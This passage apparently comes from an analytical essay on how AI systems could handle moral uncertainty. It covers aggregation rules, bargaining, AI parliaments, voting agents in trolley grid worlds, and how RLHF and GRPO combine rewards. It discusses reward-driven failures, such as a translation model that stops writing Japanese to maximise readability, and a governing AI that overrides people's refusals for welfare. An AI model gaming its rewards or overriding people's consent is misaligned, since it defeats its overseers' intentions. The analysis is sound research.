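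They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, expected value increasingly favours the options that total and critical-level views prefer, even if the agent has low credence in those views. This is because each extra life (above the threshold, for critical-level views) adds its own value on both views, so the stakes grow with the population, unlike on the view that average welfare matters.

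For example, suppose 10 billion people have a welfare of 10 each, and an AI could add more people with a welfare of 5 each. The total view favours adding them and the average view opposes it. The designers scale the two views so that raising everyone's present welfare by one unit has the same value on both. With a credence of 0.01 in the total view, the AI adds the people if it can add more than 980 billion. With a credence of 0.001, the threshold rises to about 10 trillion.

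The total view is not a fringe theory, so its influence is less embarrassing than Pascal's wager. But a governing AI's settlement plans partly determine how many people there will be, so its credence in the average view matters less as the plans it can consider become more ambitious.

### What the cures give up

Szabo and colleagues borrow two rules that statisticians use to keep a single extreme value from distorting an average. One replaces the average with a median. An option's weighted median is the score for which theories that score the option higher have a total credence of at most 0.5, and theories that score it lower also have a total credence of at most 0.5. The AI picks the option with the highest median. This rule isn't fanatical for any *k*, but once one theory has a credence above 0.5, the rule ignores all the others. In the expansion example, the medians are the consent theory's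 scores, so the AI doesn't expand. Szabo and colleagues concede that this may be a serious drawback.

Their other rule removes extreme scores before averaging. For each option, it drops the theories that give the lowest scores, up to a total credence of *k*, and does the same for the highest scores. This rule is fanatical only for credences above *k*. With *k* set to 0.1, the firefighting robot with a credence of 0.01 in deontology ignores that theory and enters the left room. Szabo and colleagues think a moderate value of *k* is probably the best compromise between stakes and credences.

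The designer then has to choose *k*, and a small difference in *k* can change the decision. In the expansion example, if *k* is below 0.4, the rule trims nothing and chooses slow expansion. If *k* is 0.4 or higher, the rule removes the total-welfare theory and chooses no expansion. The robot's choice of room changes just as abruptly. Deontology has no influence on it at a credence of 0.1, but fully determines it just above 0.1.

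Trimming whole theories has a worse consequence, which Szabo and colleagues don't discuss. Take three theories and two policies, with *k* at 0.1.

| Theory | Credence | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 102 | 90 |
| Second | 0.15 | 101 | 100 |
| Third | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

Every theory ranks A above B, but the AI chooses B. A's top score comes from the first theory, whose credence is low enough to trim, and this leaves A with an average of about 17.7. B's top score comes from the second theory, whose credence is too high to trim, so B keeps all its scores and averages 24. Designers can avoid this result by trimming exactly a tenth of the credence from each end, even if that removes only part of a theory's weight.

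Other solutions to fanaticism keep expected choiceworthiness but change its inputs. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, divides the main candidates into two groups. The first group comes from ordinary decision theory, which has its own problem with tiny chances of enormous payoffs, and Baker thinks these solutions are open to serious doubt. The second is statistical normalization, which Baker argues fails.

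One solution to fanaticism from decision theory is to cap how much value any outcome can have. This works, but it changes the theories. On the total-welfare theory, a second trillion good lives is worth as much as the first, and an AI with a cap can't represent that. Another solution is to make the agent risk-averse, for instance by weighting a chance of doing better by the square of its probability. A credence of 0.01 in an enormous gain then counts as only 0.0001, which makes the necessary stakes about 100 times higher without removing the problem. If the credence is in an enormous loss instead, the same formula raises its weight to about 0.02, so risk aversion makes the fanaticism worse. A third approach lets agents ignore possibilities they know to be false. That doesn't help much if the AI has a credence in a moral theory because nobody knows whether it is false.

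Normalization seems more promising, but in the case of the murderer at the door, range scaling let a theory with a minute credence control the decision. Variance scaling can also fail if the designers set one scale for all decisions. Suppose a theory gives a million equally weighted options the same score, except for one disaster. The disaster is about 1,000 standard deviations from the rest. With a credence of 0.01 in the theory, it still counts for 10 standard deviations, enough to control most decisions in which it comes up.

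Makins would change the numbers more radically. The agent would score an option by how much it would want that option if it supposed the theory were true, rather than by the value the theory assigns. A person needn't care a million times as much just because a theory multiplies its values by a million. The proposal is reasonable for people, who have desires of their own and balance morality against self-interest. But an AI's desires come from its training or its specification, so its designers would have to decide how strongly it should respond to each theory, which amounts to setting exchange rates again.

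Some philosophers think fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that avoiding it means turning down attractive trade-offs. For example, it seems sensible to swap a certain good for a 99% chance of one a thousand times as great, and then to keep swapping on the same terms. After 1,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000. Avoiding fanaticism can also make present choices depend on remote events they can't affect, even events in ancient Egypt. If total value is capped, for instance, the worth of a new life depends on how many good lives there have already been. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues that a general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles: that preferences shouldn't go round in circles, that any outcome could be better or worse, and a minimal dominance principle.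 But *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) calls fanaticism extremely counterintuitive and argues for a more moderate view.

These arguments are about gambles whose payoffs share a scale, so they are weaker when the enormous payoff exists only because a designer guessed how to convert one theory's units into another's. For a governing AI, some limit on the influence of low-credence theories seems worthwhile despite its drawbacks, though the designers should record where they set it and which decisions it changes.

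### Choices that are worse on every theory

Gustafsson shows that rules that avoid comparing stakes can lead an agent, over a series of choices, to a plan that is worse than another available plan according to every theory.

In the main case, the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. A new argument is about to raise its credence in one of them, say to 0.6, and the increase is equally likely to go to either theory. The agent then chooses between going up and going down, and the values of these options depend on what it has learned.

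| Theory the argument favours | Option | Value on the first theory | Value on the second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Up | 5 | 1 |
| First | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Second | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Second | Down | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent goes up in both situations, because going up is worth 5 and going down is worth 4 on the theory with a credence of 0.6. But if the first theory is true, the chance that the argument favours it is 0.6, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. Always going down has a value of 4. The numbers are the same if the second theory is true. The agent is therefore certain, before learning anything, that always going up is worse in expectation than always going down, whichever theory is true.

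In general, if the argument raises a credence to 0.5 + ε, always going up is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 0.25. The calculation doesn't require comparing one theory's units with the other's, so a sceptic about such comparisons can't reject it on those grounds.

The Borda count also selects going up both times. Range scaling and variance scaling do the same if the agent rescales the theories for each decision, because every theory then has the same gap between the two options. Choosing the option with the highest median fails too, even though it assumes a common scale, because the result always matches whichever theory has a credence above 0.5.

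The case may seem artificial, since what the agent learns about morality also determines which choice it will face. Gustafsson responds with a second case, in which a coin toss determines the choice after the agent has read the argument. Going up is now worth 7 or 1, and going down is worth 6. With a credence of 0.6, the same rules lead to a plan worth 5.3 on each theory, while always going down is worth 6.

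Another reply is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. At the start, neither theory recommends always going up, because on each theory it is better to go up only in the cases where that theory favors it. Gustafsson objects that the agent would then have to ignore the new argument, and that the starting moment has no special authority over later ones. For an AI, the obvious starting moment is the day its designers deploy it. But if it keeps to the plan it made that day, there is little point in letting it learn about morality afterwards.

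A defender of Borda or range scaling could instead set the scores using a wider list of options. The scores may be undefined if the list contains every possible option. Using every plan available at the start avoids the trap, but the agent's choice then depends on options it can no longer reach, which Gustafsson also finds implausible.

A further objection, a technical one, is that the chance that the argument favours the first theory, given that the theory is true, should be 0.5 rather than 0.6, because supposing the theory true should leave the chances of learning each thing unchanged. Gustafsson replies that a principle based on those unchanged chances would rule out even expected choiceworthiness in cases where that rule seems right. My Favourite Theory would still fail here with 0.5, since always going up would then be worth only 3.

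Expected choiceworthiness avoids the trap as long as the exchange rate stays the same. If a point on the first theory is worth more than two on the second, the agent goes up when the argument favours the first theory and down otherwise. If it is worth less than half a point, the agent does the reverse. Between those two rates, it always goes down. At either boundary rate, it is indifferent in one situation and goes down in the other. No single rate requires it to go up both times. Gustafsson concludes that expected choiceworthiness may still be the best rule even if the rates are arbitrary. This gives designers a reason to choose a rate and keep it, but doesn't tell them which one to choose. A governing AI that makes many decisions while its credences shift would have many chances to fall into the trap.

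### Parliaments and bargains

In Newberry and Ord's moral parliament, the consent theory would hold 60 of 100 seats and the total-welfare theory 40. If the delegates vote on expansion by simple majority, the consent delegates can ban it on their own, so the result is the same as under My Favourite Theory. For the minority to have any influence, the designers must let delegates trade votes across issues, require more than a simple majority, or let chance partly decide the outcome.

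Kaczmarek and colleagues use a market instead of a parliament. They give each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory, and let the representatives make deals. In Jane's case the representatives have nothing to trade, so they spend their shares separately and she splits her money 60–40.

Deals between the theories' representatives matter when separate spending would be wasteful. Suppose Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which favours paying for more births, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. If each theory's representative spends half of Jane's money, one pays for births and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both would rather fund malaria nets than achieve nothing, so they agree to spend everything on nets.

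To decide which deal the representatives reach, Kaczmarek and colleagues use John Nash's bargaining solution from 1950. It starts from a disagreement point, *d*, which is what happens if there is no deal. The solution is the option *a* that maximizes the product of the two theories' gains,

(CW₁(*a*) − CW₁(*d*)) × (CW₂(*a*) − CW₂(*d*)),

where CW₁ and CW₂ are the theories' scores and neither theory may end up worse off than at *d*. A deal that gives gains of 4 and 4 beats one that gives 2 and 6, because 16 is more than 12. In the example of the nets, spending everything on them gives each theory a gain of 3 and a product of 9, which is the highest possible.

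Multiplying one theory's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the choice unchanged. The rule therefore needs no exchange rate between theories, and a theory can't dominate the choice just because it assigns higher stakes.

Expansion can't be divided the way money can. For such choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery in which each representative's chance of deciding equals the credence in its theory. Without a deal, the AI has a 40% chance of expanding rapidly and a 60% chance of not expanding. This lottery is worth 0.4 on the total-welfare theory and 0.6 on the consent theory. Slow expansion is worth 0.7 on both, so both representatives accept it.

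This result depends on the disagreement point, as the table shows for deals among the three pure policies.

| What happens without a deal | Value on total-welfare theory | Value on consent theory | Nash bargaining chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery weighted by credence | 0.4 | 0.6 | Slow expansion |
| No expansion | 0 | 1 | No expansion |
| Rapid expansion | 1 | 0 | Rapid expansion |
| The worst result on each theory | 0 | 0 | Slow expansion |

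If the status quo continues when there is no deal, the theory that ranks it highest has a veto. In the last row, credences have no effect, so the AI would choose slow expansion even if its credence in the total-welfare theory were 0.001. In earlier work on Nash bargaining between moral theories, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt use an asymmetric version of the formula, in which the theories can have unequal bargaining weights.

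Designers must also decide whether a deal can include a lottery. If it can, the solution for the first row becomes a 95% chance of slow expansion and a 5% chance of none, because that slightly raises the product.

Sometimes no deal is possible. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which they should push a man called George in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 0.9 in one that forbids it. The lottery gives a 10% chance of killing George. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery would most probably select, which spares George. But this version does badly in Gustafsson's case, where the representatives have no deal to make, because it goes up both times. The lottery also does badly there, with an expected value of 3.64 on each theory, compared with 4 for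 always going down.

New powers can also destroy a deal. Using the machines that could settle thousands of worlds is worth 1,000 on the original total-welfare scale, so a 40% chance of using them is worth 400. Slow expansion is worth only 70, so the total-welfare representative refuses it. The AI then either takes a 40% chance of settling the worlds without anyone's agreement or, in the version without lotteries, stops expanding. Bargaining needs no exchange rate, but an option that nobody agrees to can still change the result by improving one side's position if talks fail.

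The result also depends on how the designers divide up decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing does. If she treats this as one decision, the compromise follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it, so she lets the two die and funds work on extinction. If she treats it as two decisions, no such compromise is possible within either, and she tosses a coin for each.

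Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, so she should bargain over them together. People can't plan their whole lives in detail, which keeps the bargaining manageable. A powerful AI might be able to plan thousands of policies at once, so on this reply its bargains would cover more policies as its abilities grew. An upgrade could then change what it does about housing, because concessions on housing could now be traded for concessions on space settlement.

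Bargaining can also take place between people instead of theories. Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, starts from the danger that an AI's objectives may reflect the values of only part of society. Actual people can refuse to cooperate, so designers can partly observe what would happen without a deal (the disagreement point) instead of inventing it. But using the observed outcome favours those who need the deal least. If two groups are dividing $100 and neither would get anything without a deal, Nash's formula gives them $50 each. If one group could get $40 on its own, it receives $70 and the other receives $30. Designers who think this is unfair have to choose a different disagreement point, which again requires a moral judgement.

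### A parliament of AI systems

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), the members of the parliament are separate AI systems. Dale and Saad worry about arguments that human values may be unjustified because evolution shaped them without regard to moral truth. An AI persuaded by such an argument could abandon the values its designers gave it. They propose giving power to a group of AIs that think in different ways, and letting the group act only when most or all of them agree. They conjecture that different arguments would mislead different members, so a bad argument would usually lead to inaction, which people could correct later.

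They illustrate this with three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4, trained to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them invented evidence that people believe early death is bad purely because of evolution. The three would then vote on killing a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was hypothetical. The parliament would pass the test if any of them voted no.

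This protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each has a 10% chance of approving something terrible and their errors are independent, all three approve it one time in 1,000, but if the same arguments fool all of them, that rises to one time in ten. Three copies of one model probably share many weaknesses, even if their designers train them differently afterwards. Dale and Saad suggest varying the architecture and training data as well.

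The seats needn't match credences, so designers have to choose the parliament's size and membership, what it may do, how much agreement it needs and whether its members debate. Debate could make the reasons for a decision clearer to human overseers, but it could also lead members to collude or fall into groupthink. Dale and Saad also consider term limits and a human veto. More radically, they suggest training a single AI to predict the parliament's decisions and act on them. That would be cheaper to run, but people would then depend on one system having learned to predict those decisions correctly.

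A high threshold for agreement is safe only where doing nothing is safe. Dale and Saad accept that doing nothing isn't safe in combat or on a motorway, and that a large parliament requiring consensus might never act at all. If changing course takes a unanimous vote, a single member who holds the consent theory can prevent the governing AI's society from starting to expand, and a single member who holds the total-welfare theory can keep a rapid expansion going once it is under way.

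## What trained systems show about these settings

The failures described so far come from calculations in which someone has already listed and scored the options. A trained system has to learn the scores, and its training can also set a scale or a rule for combining theories without anyone having written it down.

### Trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in small grid worlds. A trolley moves one square at a time towards *X* people, where *X* varies from 1 to 10. The agent can walk to a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it hits one bystander. In a second world, two people are on the side track, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. A third world adds a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people.

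The utilitarian theory in these worlds counts everyone who is harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes.

| World | Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch (hits 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing (hits *X*) | −*X* | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Switch (hits 2) | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing (hits *X*) | −*X* | 0 |
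| Doomsday | Switch (hits 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Doomsday | Do nothing (hits *X*) | −*X* | 0 |
| Doomsday | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

The agent can't revise its own credences, but Ecoffet and Lehman trained each agent under many different credences, so a designer could change them later without retraining the agent.

They compared two ways of combining the theories. One, Nash voting, gives each theory its own voter, a small neural network that learns to get as much as it can of what the theory values. Each voter has a budget that must last the whole episode. At every step, the voters spend from their budgets to vote for or against each move, and the agent makes the move with the highest credence-weighted total. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can do better by changing its strategy alone, and it involves no bargaining.

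Variance voting leaves no room for strategy. In situation *s*, the agent picks the move *a* that maximizes

Σ *cᵢ* × (*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *μᵢ*(*s*)) / *σᵢ*, summed over the theories.

Here *cᵢ* is the credence in theory *i*, and *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total score the agent can expect on that theory after making move *a* in situation *s*. *μᵢ*(*s*) is the mean of these totals over the available moves, and *σᵢ*² is their variance, averaged over the situations the agent meets.

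### Stakes, compromise and doomsday

In the classic world, Nash voting followed whichever theory had the higher credence, however many people were on the track. The voters had only one decision to influence, so each spent its whole budget whether *X* was 2 or 10. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in one episode and hid the second *X* until later, the voters saved part of their budget if the first problem was minor. The agent's first choice then depended partly on the stakes. A governing AI would always have more decisions ahead of it, so Nash voting's failure to account for stakes might matter less there than in a single trolley problem.

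Variance voting responded to the stakes even with one decision because *σᵢ* is an average over many situations. Rescaling the theories separately for each value of *X* would have let the higher credence win again, as it does in any choice between two options. In a simplified version with a single decision and *X* spread evenly from 1 to 10, the averaged scale makes one deontological point worth about 5.2 utilitarian points, so with equal credences the agent uses the switch when *X* is above about 6.2.

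In the double world, the switch is an obvious compromise when *X* is large. It hits one more person than pushing the man does, and deontology rates it only slightly below doing nothing. Nash voting never chose it. The voter with the higher credence could predict what its opponent would do and outvote it, so it had no reason to compromise. To fix this, Ecoffet and Lehman hid the opponent's identity during training. Each voter might face utilitarianism, deontology or an "altered" deontology that rates pushing at −1 and switching at −4. The agent then sometimes chose the switch.

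Variance voting produced the compromise without this help. In the simplified version with *X* at 10, it uses the switch whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.14 and 0.80. With *X* at 3, the range narrows to 0.57–0.80.

The advantage reversed in the doomsday world, where Nash voting ignored the doomsday action, which neither theory would ever choose, but variance voting changed from switching to doing nothing in many cases. The doomsday action scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so it widens the spread of utilitarian scores far more. Dividing by the standard deviation then shrinks the utilitarian objection to hitting *X* people. In the simplified version, the value of a deontological point rises from 5.2 utilitarian points to about 31. With *X* at 10, the agent needs a credence of about 0.78 in utilitarianism to use the switch, up from 0.37.

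The ruinous option in the expansion example caused the same fault. Averaging the scale over many situations doesn't fix it, because the doomsday action is available in all of them. The designers could delete any action that every theory ranks last, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding a third theory that favours doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would bring the action back.

They also tried adding up raw scores, first as in the table and then with all of deontology's scores multiplied by ten. With equal credences, the raw sum favours the switch on the original scores when *X* is above 2. On the multiplied scores, it favours the switch only when *X* is above 11, which never happens in this world. Variance voting gave the same result with both sets of scores.

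### Faults that come from learning over time

In a fourth world, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. The lie doesn't matter under utilitarianism and is mildly wrong under deontology, so lying and then not pushing is pointless under both theories. The agent often did this when trained with Q-learning, a standard learning method.

Q-learning scores a move by assuming that the best possible moves will follow it. The utilitarian score for lying therefore assumed that the agent would go on to push the man, but at the next step deontology had enough votes to prevent it. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by scoring each move according to what the combined agent actually does next. Gustafsson's agent ended up with a bad plan because its credences changed, whereas this agent did so with fixed credences because each theory's scores were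 calculated as if that theory would choose every later move.

Learning can also make the scale unstable, because the scale both depends on which situations the agent meets and affects which ones it meets next. In one constructed example with equal credences, going one way gives the two theories variances of 1,252 and 1,300. This difference slightly favours the theory that prefers the other way, so the agent changes course. The variances then swap, and the agent changes back. It never settles, though Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that it would if it could choose each way half the time.

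They decided against picking a theory at random at every step. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 favours the doomsday action, it has about a 63% chance of being picked at least once in 1,000 steps. That is a serious problem for any lottery between theories that an AI repeats often. Running the lottery only once doesn't help much if many teams deploy their own agents.

These worlds give good evidence of how such effects arise but poor evidence of how often they would. Each result comes from one training run. Nash voting was often unstable, and with two double trolley problems in a row it never settled. In unstable cases, Ecoffet and Lehman chose by eye the result that seemed to best represent the equilibrium. The arithmetic behind the doomsday effect doesn't depend on how training went, so it should carry over to larger systems that use the same rule. But the worlds provide little evidence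 about how a governing AI would score real policies, because the designers supplied every score in advance and the agent couldn't invent new options.

### How preference training combines conflicting judgements

Developers of language models rarely write down credences or exchange rates between moral theories. One common way of giving a model values is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model that predicts which response people will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high rewards. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a person preferring response *a* to response *b* is

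1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))),

where *r* is the reward. Everyone's comparisons go into a single set of rewards, even if the people who made them disagree about morality.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that this procedure implicitly combines people's preferences by a Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof. When the rewards fit the data as well as possible, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Because a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, the rewards rank the responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative, which is their Borda score.

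*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, while three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so training favours red, although three of the five people like blue best.

A routine step in preparing the data can change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace split judgements with the majority's answer before fitting the rewards, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one. Training then ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by majority vote, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue beats both red and green by three to two, so it replaces red as the winner.

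Suppose 60% of the raters hold the consent theory and 40% the total-welfare theory, and they compare answers recommending each of the three expansion policies. The fitted rewards are about 0.27 for no expansion, 0 for slow expansion and −0.27 for rapid expansion. These rewards would be the same if slow expansion scored 99 on the total-welfare theory instead of 70, because a comparison records only which answer a rater prefers.

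The last stage of training can turn this small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour, depending on how strongly developers choose to push the model towards high rewards. If the model starts out equally likely to recommend each policy, it will recommend no expansion about 43% of the time at a strength of 1 and about 93% at a strength of 10, neither of which matches the 60% who hold the consent theory.

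Near-duplicate answers can change which answer wins. Suppose the model also produces a clumsier version of the answer recommending slow expansion, and every rater prefers the clear version. The clear version now wins two thirds of its comparisons on average, against 60% for no expansion, so training favours slow expansion. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives a response less weight when many similar responses surround it. Someone has to define similarity, much as someone has to decide which options are the same when weighting them under variance scaling.

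These results describe an ideal case with unlimited data and a separate reward for every response. Real reward models have to generalize, and this can break even the most basic guarantee. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, for some sets of responses and people, a common type of reward model ranks one response above another that everybody prefers. The model isn't flexible enough to fit every comparison, so it gets some wrong, and these can include unanimous ones. Adjusting credences separately for each action led to the same kind of failure.

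### What comparisons leave out

Preference comparisons don't record how much people care, so training on them can miss the option with the most total utility. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which that option isn't the best answer to any single query and the Borda count doesn't select it.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a limit on how much worse the response selected by the Borda count can be than the best one. The limit depends on how reliably raters pick the response they value more. If they do so 99.3% of the time when the two responses are at opposite ends of the utility scale, the best response can have at most about 6.4 times the average utility of the selected one. That guarantee is rather weak, and results of this kind already assume that everyone's utility is on one common scale.

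If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one split evenly between two strongly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain conditions, to identify the different groups and their sizes. Developers could then openly choose a rule for combining the groups' preferences.

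Some developers may prefer to train without a single reward. Nash learning from human feedback trains the model so that no rival model's answers would win more than half of the comparisons against its own. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the model spreads its answers over several options. In the expansion case, a majority prefers no expansion to each alternative, so the model would always recommend no expansion. The 40% who hold the total-welfare theory would have no influence, as under My Favourite Theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that Borda-like training can also ignore minorities, by smoothing away preferences that are rare but important.

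### When one reward drowns out another

Developers often train a model on several rewards at once, such as one for accuracy and one for brevity. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt and adds up the rewards for each answer. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals. Training makes answers that score above zero more likely.

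This procedure lets the reward with the widest spread dominate training. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the correlation between the training signal and each reward. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the formula gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98. The researchers also trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The table shows the results for one of them, a version of Llama. A separate language model judged how often each trained model's translations beat the original model's.

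| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Each reward rescaled separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One output was a plain English sentence with a readability score of 0.99. Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by dividing the rewards by their own standard deviations before adding them together, which amounts to variance normalization. The win rate also rose for the other two models.

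The repair may also have the doomsday problem. One very bad answer in a group stretches the scale of whichever reward penalizes it most, which makes that reward count for less among the remaining answers. Ichihara and colleagues didn't test for this.

Equal spreads don't guarantee equal influence either. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly in no more than 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Keeping answers short is easier than getting them right. A small model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy at first fell. In a larger model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, while cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

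A designer who gives a moral view a credence of 0.5 may find that it has far more or far less than half the influence on the trained model. For example, a ban on certain words is probably much easier for a model to learn than fairness to people outside the conversation, so a model trained with equal weights on the two could end up mostly following the ban.

Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct worked better. With this change, accuracy on AIME under Liu and colleagues' own method rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length now had a steady effect. But making one reward conditional on another changes the rule for combining them. If the designers of a governing AI rewarded welfare only when a policy met a standard of consent, they would give consent priority, and no gain in welfare could make up for missing the standard.

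GRPO has another fault, which resembles Nash voting's insensitivity to stakes. Suppose two answers are graded on two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the algorithm scores them −0.71 and 0.71. The scores are the same if the better answer earns both rewards. Rescaling each reward separately, as Liu and colleagues do, doubles the scores in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41.

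Leaving out the division by the standard deviation has had mixed results. When Liu and colleagues did this in training a small model to use software tools, 0% of its answers were in the correct format, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO and 81% for their method. But in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving it out improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. The rewards there were noisy and close together, so dividing by a small standard deviation mainly amplified the noise. The same could happen when a moral theory scores the options almost equally and the AI's estimates of those scores are rough.

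Researchers are still revising these formulas. *CorrGRPO* (2026) changes only the algorithm's divisor, so that large-scale rewards no longer dominate it. It doesn't change the total reward, so the developers' original exchange rates still determine which answers rank higher.

None of these rewards represents a moral theory, and the models are small. The results still bear on moral uncertainty because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what a reward measures, but they can't show which moral views would come to dominate in a much larger model.

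### Language models that apply moral theories

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, used language models to calculate expected choiceworthiness. They trained three copies of the model DeBERTa, one each on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave the theories equal credence because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for them. To put the theories on a common scale, they divided each theory's scores by the standard deviation across the options being compared, because a representative set of options was hard to choose.

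On short descriptions of everyday conduct, the combined system matched common-sense judgements 82.3% of the time, while the separate models did so between 71.5% and 77.1% of the time. The improvement may have little to do with moral uncertainty, because combining three noisy classifiers usually helps even when they all measure the same thing. If three models with those separate accuracies made independent mistakes, a simple majority vote would be right about 84% of the time.

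The scale had little effect in their other test, which used pairs of actions, because with two options and equal credences the method reduces to a majority vote. Takeshita and colleagues didn't test moral dilemmas, where the theories' stakes would matter most. Three doctoral students in philosophy who assessed the system agreed that it wouldn't help experts, because it gave no reasons.

Newer models do give reasons, and *MOREBENCH* (2025) measures how good those reasons are. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and another language model checks which criteria a model's reasoning meets. The 14 models tested met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. They met only 47.9% of those for weighing conflicting considerations, with individual models ranging from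 26.9% to 65.1%.

A separate set of 150 scenarios tested whether models could reason within a named theory. The models averaged 65.9% for Kantian deontology and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% for a form of contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. Because the models were told which theory to use, these scores don't measure their credence in it. The gap between theories matters more if a designer asks one model to score policies on every theory, since its scores will be less reliable for some theories than for others.

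The benchmark can't measure exchange rates either. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in the same cases, the two sets scored almost equally, at 0.53 and 0.55. That is a sensible way to grade reasoning about hard cases, but it means two models could get the same marks even if one always overrides people's refusals for the sake of welfare and the other never does.

### What Claude's constitution leaves to training

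The guidance on moral uncertainty in Anthropic's constitution for Claude states no credences or exchange rates, so training has to supply them. The calibration that the constitution asks for would also be hard to check. We can check a weather forecaster's calibration by seeing whether it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance, but we can't check a model's moral credences this way because there is no record of which moral theories turned out to be true. In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, rickmossart complains that the guidance should be firmer.

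An essay on the legal site Lawfare quotes the constitution's contrast between "clear rules and decision procedures" and good judgement applied in context, and says Anthropic chooses judgement. The essay calls the result Aristotelian to its core. If that is right, choosing judgement over a formula already leans towards virtue ethics.

Anthropic sets some priorities for Claude. For example, it wants Claude to put Anthropic's more specific guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, and it says those guidelines should never conflict with the constitution. These priorities determine which instructions come first, but not how large a gain in welfare would justify overriding someone's refusal.

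There is a reasonable case for leaving the numbers out, because a written exchange rate could be badly wrong and a model with good judgement might respond to details that a formula would miss. But outsiders then have no stated rate to criticize. Anthropic says that the constitution plays a crucial role in training but that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it, and promises to report differences in the documents it publishes about each model. A trained model might not follow even a published rate, since the weight on length did little to change the behaviour of Liu and colleagues' models.

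The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic says some of its models for specialized uses don't fully fit it, so it might not apply to a model built to govern.

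## Uncertainty about the settings and the regress it starts

The designers of the governing AI have seen good arguments for more than one aggregation rule and may not want to rely on just one. Suppose they give the AI a credence of 0.5 in maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which chooses slow expansion, and 0.5 in the Borda count, which chooses no expansion. The credences in the moral theories and the common scale stay the same. The AI now needs a further rule to combine these two rules.

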